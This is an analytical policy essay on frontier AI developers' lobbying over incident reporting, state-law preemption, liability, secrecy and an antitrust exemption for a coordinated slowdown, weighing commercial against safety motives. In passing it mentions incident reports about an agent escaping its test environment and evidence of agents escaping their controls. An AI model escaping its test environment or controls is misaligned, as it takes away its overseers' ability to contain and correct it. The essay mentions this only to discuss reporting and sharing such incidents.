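The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, contrasted this with the executives' plans to ask the UN for oversight. In the Council, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China did not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026).

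尚 and 谭 (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, that Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls. Britain's foreign secretary wanted transparency from AI companies and better defenses against AI accidents, which was closest to what the companies had asked for. The United States, China and Russia can each veto UN Security Council resolutions, so a binding one was unlikely. Altman's requests didn't require one, because countries can agree on how to classify an incident without the Council.

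### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union already had binding rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns this and other duties into specific steps. Its time limits for reporting start when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident.

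| What the model led to, or probably led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company must then update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. It gets more time to report a death than a computer break-in, which seems reasonable because a stolen model can do more damage every day, while proving that a model contributed to a death may take longer. The two biologists' finding wouldn't count as an incident here either, though the Code separately requires the company to report to the AI Office on a new model's risks around the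 time of its release.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Their reasons had little to do with emergencies. Anthropic wrote that the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. OpenAI used its announcement to urge Europe to focus less on regulation and more on building. Google signed but worried that the Code might slow approvals, expose trade secrets and depart from European copyright law.

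xAI's partial signature says more about its preferences. It rejected the copyright chapter as "over-reach" but accepted the emergency provisions, when it could have refused the whole document. Meta refused everything, citing legal uncertainties and measures that it thought went far beyond the Act. It didn't single out incident reporting, and it still has to report serious incidents because the duty is in the Act. By refusing, Meta mainly avoided committing itself to the Code's specific deadlines.

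According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, while California officials said it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The EU's broader definition of an incident probably contributed to the difference. GovAI also identified two gaps in the European system, which requires neither independent investigations of incidents nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Without that sharing, a developer such as Mistral might repeat a mistake that OpenAI had already reported to EU officials.

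The Act would have applied to the companies even if they hadn't signed, so their signatures are better evidence of what they can tolerate than of what they want.

### Google DeepMind, Mistral and the Chinese developers

Google DeepMind, which is based in London, doesn't appear to have published a request to the British government or the EU about AI emergencies. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has suggested in interviews that an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency could monitor unsafe AI projects, but he hasn't turned this into a plan for incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each signed a memorandum with the British government in 2025. These covered subjects such as research, public services and work with UK AISI, but they don't seem to set out what either side would do in a crisis.

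Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the leading French developer Mistral, joined dozens of other European business leaders in July 2025 in an open letter asking the EU to delay applying important parts of the AI Act for two years. Mistral was still among the first companies to sign the Code. It doesn't seem to have asked any government for emergency channels or response capacity. This may be partly because its models were less capable than the leading American ones, although less capable models can also help attackers.

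No Chinese developer appears to have made a public request comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and none had signed the Code as of August 2025. Some have made promises about their own conduct. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, for example, Zhipu AI and 15 other companies committed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Chinese companies mostly deal with their ministries in private, so the lack of public requests is poor evidence of what they want. Still, American developers proposed agreed slowdowns, and the companies they most feared would overtake them did not publicly propose the same.

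### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

A safety group criticized the Call as weak, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The criticism is fair, and the companies can't easily argue that deadlines are impractical, because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had all accepted the EU's. The Call could have copied the EU's deadlines of two and five days for the most urgent incidents. As it stands, a company could send an alert three months late and still claim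 to have kept its promise.

The governments missing from the Call matter even more. France can ask OpenAI for an alert under the Call, but the US government has promised France nothing, even though it may know about an incident that the company has missed or doesn't want to discuss. Google's absence is harder to interpret, because it had accepted stricter duties in the Code and so probably didn't object to alerts as such.

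### What the companies told Washington and other capitals

| Company and period | In Washington | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March–July 2025 | Sharing information with the government should be voluntary | Signed the EU Code, with reporting limits of 2 to 15 days |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Congress should pass mandatory rules, and the US should lead on global standards | Countries should agree on standards and decide for themselves how to put them into law |
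| Anthropic, June–September 2026 | A federal agency should be able to block dangerous models | Countries should make narrow agreements, verify them and notify each other of major incidents |

In September, OpenAI made much the same technical requests everywhere: shared measurements, incident reports and ways to exchange warnings. Its account of who should be in charge changed with the audience. One heading in its proposal of 21 September reads "The United States should lead", and Ruberry (2026) reported on the proposal under the title *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* told American readers that leading on international standards required "a strong national foundation". Two days after the proposal, Altman told the Council that no person, company or country should use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone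 else.

These positions are compatible if America leads by persuading others, and OpenAI made the first two public. But they differ in emphasis, and a diplomat who heard only the speech might expect an equal say in the standards, then discover that OpenAI wanted an agency of the US Commerce Department to coordinate the work. This arrangement also had a practical advantage, because an administration that rejected global governance was more likely to accept standards that its own agency coordinated.

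Anthropic had asked Washington for more intelligence collection on adversaries' AI and closer work with the Five Eyes allies, but at the UN Amodei wanted some agreements that all countries, including rivals, could join. A government can spy on a rival and still agree with it to ban a weapon, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, and the spying may help it check that the rival is complying. Amodei doesn't seem to have asked the Council for the blocking authority he wanted from Congress, probably because no international body could enforce it against an American company.

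A simpler explanation for the change in OpenAI's position between March and July 2025 is that Europe had already passed a law and the United States hadn't, so OpenAI was asking for voluntary rules where it still had a choice. Its June 2026 blueprint cited US companies' signatures on the EU Code to American legislators as a sign of international cooperation, but the reporting rule it proposed to them had no deadline.

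## What did developers ask for in return?

Developers who offered governments access to their models and incident reports also asked for benefits in return. OpenAI explicitly called this an exchange in March 2025. Later proposals read less like an exchange, but most of the benefits reappeared in some form: relief from state laws, limits on disclosure, an advantage in selling to the government, and legal protection for cooperating with competitors.

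### Relief from state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI offered to work voluntarily with the federal government on testing, and in return wanted preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law on the same subject. In an interview quoted by Insurance Journal, Lehane said part of the incentive for sharing models ought to be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". He complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI-related bills that year. But he proposed preempting only state rules on "frontier model security", while many state proposals dealt with matters like deepfakes and bias. His one example was SB 1047, which California's governor had already vetoed. OpenAI was therefore asking mainly for protection from laws that states might pass later.

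The Commerce Department couldn't have granted preemption itself, because that takes an act of Congress, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote. OpenAI's proposal also set no minimum for what a company had to share, so a developer might have submitted one model for a brief test, withheld the next and still claimed the relief.

In its submission that month, Google also supported federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, but didn't ask for it in exchange for testing. Meta also wanted the federal government to restrain state AI laws. Microsoft's position is harder to establish from its own documents, but in June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

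Preemption is probably worth more to a large developer as protection against the strictest state than as a way to reduce paperwork. Suppose each state's frontier law costs a developer $5 million a year in lawyers and audits. Ten such laws would cost $50 million, or 0.25% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion. If one state delayed a model that brings in $6 billion a year, each month of delay would cost the company $500 million.

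By June 2026 OpenAI had reversed the order. It proposed "reverse federalism", in which states would develop safety rules, Congress would adopt and strengthen them, and federal law would displace state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" only after that. States would keep control of subjects like child protection and electricity. This offer is much better for the public than the 2025 one because companies would accept binding duties before getting relief from state laws.

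Anthropic set a higher bar, opposing any preemption of state law unless Congress enacted a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, which presumably include a power to block dangerous models. Even then, states would lose only the functions that Congress expressly took over, such as testing for catastrophic risks, and courts would resolve any ambiguity in the states' favor.

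The difference would matter if, for example, New York later required every developer to have a tested shutdown system. OpenAI's framework would probably preempt that law even if Congress had set no rule on shutdown, because loss of control is one of the risks the framework covers. Under Anthropic's wording, the law would remain in force unless Congress had expressly reserved that subject for federal law.

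Anthropic may have been willing to accept less in negotiations. Its own draft variant of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than the original in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it would preempt so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. A leaked draft is better evidence of what a company will trade than a published framework is, though weaker evidence of its settled position.

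### The gap between state and federal law

State law could also lapse before the federal system that replaces it is working. For example, Congress could pass a law in March 2027 that immediately displaces state reporting rules and tells an agency to write federal ones. If the agency took two years, California could not enforce its 24-hour reporting limit for a 2028 incident that put lives at imminent risk, and the developer would have no federal duty to report it. Two years is optimistic, given that the 2022 law on cyber-incident reporting still had no final rule in November 2026.

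OpenAI's plan is particularly exposed to this risk because evaluations would become mandatory only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. OpenAI wanted preemption once the federal framework was "in place", which could mean when the president signs the law or when CAISI can carry out the evaluations. Anthropic's condition has a similar weakness because it depends on what Congress "enacts".

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, closes this gap. It uses much of Anthropic's wording but would leave states with full authority until Congress "enacts and implements" a strong framework. Congress could apply this condition to each duty separately. California's reporting rule would then end when federal officials began receiving reports, and its rules on safety plans would end when a federal agency began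 enforcing its own. State rules could also take effect again automatically if Congress stopped funding the agency.

### Where preemption stands

As of early December 2026, Congress hasn't passed a law that displaces the state frontier laws, but the administration has tried to weaken state AI laws on its own. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are preempted wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC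 had no power to preempt such laws.

Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI. xAI's suit is clearer evidence of its attitude to state regulation than anything it has published on emergencies, although the Colorado law wasn't a frontier-safety law.

The terms have kept changing in Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The three-year limit would let states act again if they found the federal system inadequate, but it could expire before CAISI was ready. In September, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on developers,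 and let the federal government block unsafe models. That draft was closer to the bargain Anthropic had described in June.

Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas. On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force.

| Proposal | State laws that would give way | What states would keep |
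|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Rules on frontier model security, for companies that take part | Other AI laws |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Laws on the same frontier safety risks | Areas such as child protection, electricity and AI education |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Only functions that Congress expressly takes over | Everything else, including lawsuits under state law |
| FRONTIER Act | New duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | General laws, rules for firms and people who use AI, protections for minors, and state purchasing |
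| Trahan, November 2026 | Laws weaker than the federal one | Any more protective law |

A federal floor would close the gap in protection, but it would give the companies little of what they wanted, since they would still have to satisfy the strictest state. It would also be hard to apply. If a federal law allowed 72 hours for urgent reports but covered every theft of model weights, it would be weaker than California's law on deadlines and stronger on theft, and a judge would have to decide which state provisions survived.

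Democrats will control both chambers from January, which makes a federal minimum standard more likely than it was in the summer. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected that the midterms could bring a federal standard but wouldn't end the patchwork of state laws.

### Protection from lawsuits

OpenAI's 2025 proposal would have given participating companies "liability protections including preemption" of state frontier rules. "Including" implies other protections, but Lehane didn't list them. He did complain of uncertainty from "state-based liability regimes". American injury law is mostly state law, so a broad protection could have stopped victims from suing a developer whose model had contributed to an attack.

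Google wanted the law to distinguish developers from the businesses that deploy their models, because it thought those businesses were often better placed to understand and manage the risks of a particular use. Meta had made a related complaint about SB 1047 and open models in 2024. The argument is reasonable when a hospital makes a mistake in connecting a model to its drug pumps. It is much less reasonable when a model can help a novice make a pathogen, because then the danger comes from the model itself and the developer is best placed to find it.

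By June 2026 OpenAI opposed "blanket safe harbors". A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions, and the word "blanket" left room for narrower ones. Anthropic's stricter rule was that complying with the federal regime would not in itself give a company immunity, a safe harbor or even a presumption that it wasn't liable.

Suppose the two biologists' company completes every required test and releases its model, and a criminal then uses the model to start an outbreak. With immunity, the victims' case would end once the company proved it had complied. If the law instead presumed in the company's favor, the victims would have to overcome that presumption. Under Anthropic's rule, the company could show the jury its test results as evidence of care, but the victims could respond with an email in which the biologists warned that the tests were too easy.

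Preemption can also create immunity by accident. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that a patient injured by a balloon catheter couldn't sue its maker under state law. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the device before sale, and the federal statute barred states from adding their own requirements. The court counted the duties enforced through injury lawsuits among those requirements. The parallel is imperfect because CAISI wouldn't approve models under OpenAI's plan, but a carelessly worded AI law could have the same effect. Anthropic guarded against this by stating that federal law should not displace claims under state statutes or common law outside the functions Congress took over. OpenAI wanted to preserve accountability for severe harms but proposed no equivalent wording.

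### Secrecy for what companies share

Anyone can request records from federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, and most states have similar laws. Without an exemption, a newspaper or a competitor could ask for a developer's incident report the day after the government received it. In 2025 OpenAI wanted "strong protections" for any information companies shared with the government. Anthropic's framework would exempt incident reports from public-records laws, as California's SB 53 already does.

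Federal law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, this protection has covered much of what a business normally keeps private. A special exemption would mainly assure companies, before they sent a report, that officials wouldn't release it. Nobody would have to argue over whether an embarrassing account of a failed safeguard counts as commercial information. A 2002 law similarly protects information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security about weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

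The case for an exemption is strongest before a weakness is fixed, because a report explaining how an agent escaped its test environment could help an attacker. But permanently exempting the whole report would also hide facts that are merely embarrassing, such as a company's third similar failure in a year. It would be better to protect technical details for as long as they are dangerous and release the rest after a year or two. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic suggested a time limit.

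For public documents, OpenAI wanted "appropriate redactions" to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. "Proprietary" can cover nearly anything a company would rather not publish. Anthropic would also let companies remove trade secrets and security details, but only as far as necessary, and they would have to note what kind of information was missing. Independent evaluators would see the full risk report and publish their view on whether the redactions were justified. These conditions would make it harder for a company to hide a bad result by redacting it, while placing very little burden on honest companies.

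Google's 2025 submission opposed disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets, help competitors copy products or show adversaries how to get around safeguards. The first two objections mainly protect Google, while the third addresses a public concern.

### Selling to the government

OpenAI's 2025 scheme would also have given participants "glide paths" to government contracts, including national-security work. Before an agency can use a cloud service, the supplier normally has to pass a security review that can take a year or more. A glide path would presumably shorten this review for companies that had already let the government test their models. OpenAI also wanted fewer barriers to companies' own work on national-security subjects.

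Some of this is sensible, because a government that has already tested a model needn't repeat every check before buying it. But it also makes the testing less voluntary, since a company that declined could lose sales to one that agreed. A testing agency might also hesitate to criticize a supplier that other departments wanted to use. The leading companies evidently didn't need an easier route to government sales, since in mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic and Google had also asked in March for easier government purchasing of AI, but to get agencies to use more of it, not as a reward for testing.

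In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a restriction in place of the reward. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that hadn't undergone a "recognized safety evaluation", and in sensitive settings they wouldn't buy products that relied on unevaluated frontier models. This would favor companies that already had testing agreements with CAISI, while Chinese developers would find it much harder to qualify.

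Open models could also be at a disadvantage. OpenAI wanted evaluators to assess each system as agencies would use it, including its safeguards. That is good practice, but if five small contractors each adapt the same open model differently, CAISI might need to run five evaluations, while a single evaluation could cover a service that OpenAI sells to every agency. Congress could reduce this disadvantage by letting contractors reuse most of an earlier evaluation and test only what they had changed.

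OpenAI's largest requests for public money were separate from these proposals. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to work with Congress to extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI data centers and servers (Lehane, 2025). At the credit's 35% rate for new projects, each $1 billion of qualifying spending would save a company $350 million in tax, more than the maximum value of OpenAI's Pentagon contract.

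### Permission to cooperate with rivals

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal almost automatically, and judge most other cooperation by weighing its harms to competition against its benefits to competition. An agreement among four developers to delay their next models looks a lot like a limit on output, because customers get worse products than they would if the four had kept competing. Good motives may not make it legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, unsafe structures.

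Sharing safety information is usually less risky, but it can reveal commercial details that rivals don't need. Suppose the two biologists' company warns three rivals on 1 March that its model, due on 22 March, can help make a pathogen. The rivals need to know about the dangerous ability so that they can test their own models for it, but they don't need the release date. From the date, they could infer that a competitor may be late and that they can delay their own launches or keep prices up. Blocking suspected bad customers can also be legally risky. If every developer refuses service to an account that one of them has wrongly accused of distillation, the customer could sue them for a group boycott.

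In June 2026, both companies had asked for help with this kind of sharing. OpenAI wanted "legal certainty" for developers to exchange threat intelligence, testing methods and lessons from incidents. Anthropic wanted channels for developers to report distillation attacks to a federal agency and to each other. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July for a narrow exemption covering threat information. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year.

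In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down together. He wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least allow them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call the same day and promised to match a commitment Anthropic had made on outside evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). But Altman didn't think companies needed to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work on safety.

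They were partly talking about different things. A company can improve its safeguards, admit evaluators or pause its own training without asking anyone, as OpenAI did later that month, but it can't safely promise a rival that it will pause if the rival does.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, but not Meta or Microsoft. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published the essay.

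The subscribers object to "collective restraint", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees at several laboratories described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and called on the government to support a global slowdown of automated AI development.

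That statement probably helps the companies as much as the subscribers, because US antitrust law generally protects competitors who jointly lobby the government. The subscribers also have to prove an agreement, and four executives who praise the same idea in public haven't necessarily made one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based on public statements. The complaint would be much stronger with a private message in which one company promised another that it would delay a model.

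Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because successful plaintiffs recover three times their losses. If 40 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for six months, their losses would total $240 million, and a successful suit would cost the companies $720 million.

A waiver from the administration might not have prevented this lawsuit. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but it generally takes a statute to stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. The Defense Production Act already lets companies cooperate under voluntary agreements that the government approves and supervises, and it gives them a defense against antitrust claims. Officials used it during the Covid-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could coordinate. It might suit the mediated talks Amodei wanted, but only if the administration agreed to convene them.

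The administration has shown little interest in granting an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that in September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that sought both regulation and exemptions. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that the administration had dismissed the exemption as an attempt to keep out competitors. The article described companies approaching Congress and regulators about a "broad" exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, a bigger request than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

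### Guidance instead of an exemption

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. Several preferred letters in which the Justice Department or the FTC reviews a specific plan in advance. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress competition. Another thought Congress would probably write a poor exemption, and a third thought technology would soon make an exemption obsolete. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and published the answers without names, so this isn't a survey of the whole field. But business lobbies don't usually oppose protecting companies from lawsuits, so the Chamber's choice of panel probably doesn't explain the opposition to an exemption.

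The two agencies' guidance is also badly out of date. They last issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and were revising them in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Companies can still do some joint safety work before the new version is ready. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for this work than the debate over a waiver suggests. For example, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already contains an antitrust exemption for exchanging technical signs of a cyberattack. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June would have extended that law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Congress could extend the exemption to evidence of dangerous biological abilities and of agents escaping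 their controls, while continuing to forbid any exchange of prices or release dates.

An agreed slowdown is different because it clearly limits competition, and guidance can't make that legal. A private agreement would also let the companies decide how long customers should wait. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. Whatever the companies' motives, a public rule that told every developer when to stop would solve the legal problem better than an exemption, since a company doesn't need its rivals' agreement to obey a law. The rule would also bind developers that refused to join the talks.

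American permission wouldn't protect the companies in Europe either. Constantin notes that they have nobody there to ask for a waiver. This is nearly right, because since 2004 companies have generally had to judge for themselves whether their cooperation complies with EU competition law, although the European Commission can offer informal guidance. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, who held back technology that would have reduced harm, AI developers would be holding back technology that might cause it. They would still have to persuade the Commission that this difference made their agreement legal.

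## How far do commercial interests explain what developers supported and opposed?

Confidentiality, an antitrust waiver and relief from state laws would all be worth money to an AI company. A company that sincerely feared its own models might also want some of these things, so their commercial value doesn't establish why companies asked for them.

### What would count as evidence

A request is evidence about a developer's motives only if a company concerned solely with profit would be more or less likely to make it than one concerned solely with preventing catastrophes. For example, an observer might start out thinking a developer is equally likely to be either kind. If nine in ten companies of each kind would ask for intelligence about spies, that request leaves the odds at one to one. If six in ten safety-minded companies would ask for a law that could stop their own products, but only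 one in ten profit-minded companies would, that request raises the odds that the developer is safety-minded to six to one.

| Request | Would a company that wanted only profit make it? | Would a company that wanted only safety make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Government help against spies | Yes, to protect valuable property | Yes, because thieves may misuse the model |
| Public money for stockpiles and spare grid parts | Yes, if taxpayers pay | Yes |
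| Costly rules for small or open competitors | Yes | Only if their models are dangerous |
| Fewer advanced chips for Chinese developers | Yes, if it sells models and not chips | Probably, if it trusts its own government more than China's |
| Relief from state law with nothing in its place | Yes | No |
| Tax credits and easier government contracts | Yes | Not for safety reasons |
| A government power to stop its releases | Not usually | Yes, if it trusted the tests |
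| Outside checks on models it uses internally | Not usually | Yes |

Requests for secure channels, classified testing and stockpiles are almost no evidence of a developer's motives. Requests for tax credits or for a power to block releases are better evidence, but a company can profit even from a duty that binds it if the duty hurts competitors more. A testing law that cost every developer $50 million a year would take 0.25% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $500 million.

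Companies also mix the two motives. A chief executive can believe that a rule would save lives and also see that it would cause problems for a rival.

### Research on regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to this, because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials depend on those companies for expertise.

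*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) defines regulatory capture more broadly, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and was caused by industry influence. Lobbying therefore isn't capture if it fails or if the law it produces is good. Most of the requests from 2024 to 2026 can't yet count as capture by this definition, because Congress hasn't acted on them.

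In January and February 2024, researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. In 15 of the interviews, experts said that industry influences policy through agenda-setting, which includes steering officials towards some risks and away from others. Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hurt competitors, and one of them thought that barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run already cost a billion dollars. Another thought developers weren't seeking such barriers because they had yet to turn their products into successful businesses, a reason that no longer applies.

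Most of the interviewees didn't believe that companies had already captured US policy. The interviews can't show how companies behaved in private, but they suggest what to look for, mainly requests that would weaken or delay the rules.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reached a similar result by a different method. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases, and the most common type included the argument that regulation stifles innovation. These counts measure what journalists reported, and stories about summits naturally contain a lot of argument about regulation. But the finding fits both the interviews and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which observes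 that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulations instead of seeking new ones to keep rivals out.

Officials may also come to depend on whatever evidence companies give them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) by using software to extract the citations from 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities, governments and civil society organizations cited significantly more research and law than businesses did.

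Companies don't seem to be overwhelming officials with studies, at least in public comments. But a developer's most useful knowledge is about its own unreleased models, and there is often no published study of that to cite. Tran and colleagues also repeat a warning from earlier research that a rule can match one group's wishes without that group having captured the regulator. Even if Congress passed Anthropic's framework word for word, showing capture would still require evidence that the result was bad for the public.

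In July 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a "Frontier AI Standards Body" that would test models before release, with industry funding and federal oversight, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Reviews would start as voluntary and could later become binding. The proposal is hard to classify. Industry money would let the body hire good testers quickly, but a body that depends on Google and its competitors for its budget might hesitate to fail their models.

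### Which companies Anthropic's thresholds would cover

Anthropic's proposed thresholds are 10^25 training operations and either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. A company that wanted to burden small rivals would set them low.

The training limit of 10^25 operations is fairly low. A common estimate of a model's training operations is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, which cost $14 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can afford that,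 so small companies are exempt mainly because of the financial limits.

Most developers don't publish their training compute or AI revenue, so the following list relies partly on inferences from published model sizes and each company's general scale.

| Developer | More than 10^25 operations? | Above a financial limit? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
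| Meta | Yes, since 2024 | Yes, on research spending | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| Microsoft | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Nvidia | Yes, for a model it released in 2024 | Yes, on research spending | Yes, if it still trains models that large |
| Mistral | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | Not for the model underlying R1 | Unclear | Unclear, and hard to enforce |
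| Start-up with $300 million in revenue and $600 million in research spending | Possibly | No | No |

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are much richer than Anthropic and could pay for compliance more easily. The companies these thresholds exempt are mostly small, and a self-interested incumbent would most want to slow their growth. Stigler's version of regulatory capture therefore fits the thresholds poorly.

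A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested another motive that fits better. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend little more while their competitors have to catch up. The Semafor article *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) made a similar point about government testing, which Anthropic had already accepted voluntarily. Anthropic also publishes safety frameworks and reports on its models. A law requiring all this would probably create more new work for xAI or Meta. The framework might also hurt a fast-growing challenger in the year it passed $500 million in revenue, when compliance would cost the most relative to its income.

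More seriously, the limit on training would not have covered DeepSeek's R1, the model whose answers about biological weapons Anthropic had used as a warning. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the limit, and the further training that turned the model into R1 probably added too little to bring the total over it.

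R1 was also free to download, so it competed with Anthropic's products on price. A rule designed to hurt such competitors would have included it. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may need less training over time and that a limit based on capabilities may make more sense later, but its own account of R1 implies that such a limit already made more sense.

### Open-weight models

In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organized a letter supporting open-weight models. Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed, and Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic was conspicuously absent.

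The signatures closely match what the companies sell. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run any model, so it benefits when models are free. Microsoft rents out computers that run both open and closed models. Google and Meta have released open models. OpenAI has too, although it mostly sells access to closed ones. Anthropic sells only closed models, and it had the most to lose that month from Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with frontier-level performance.

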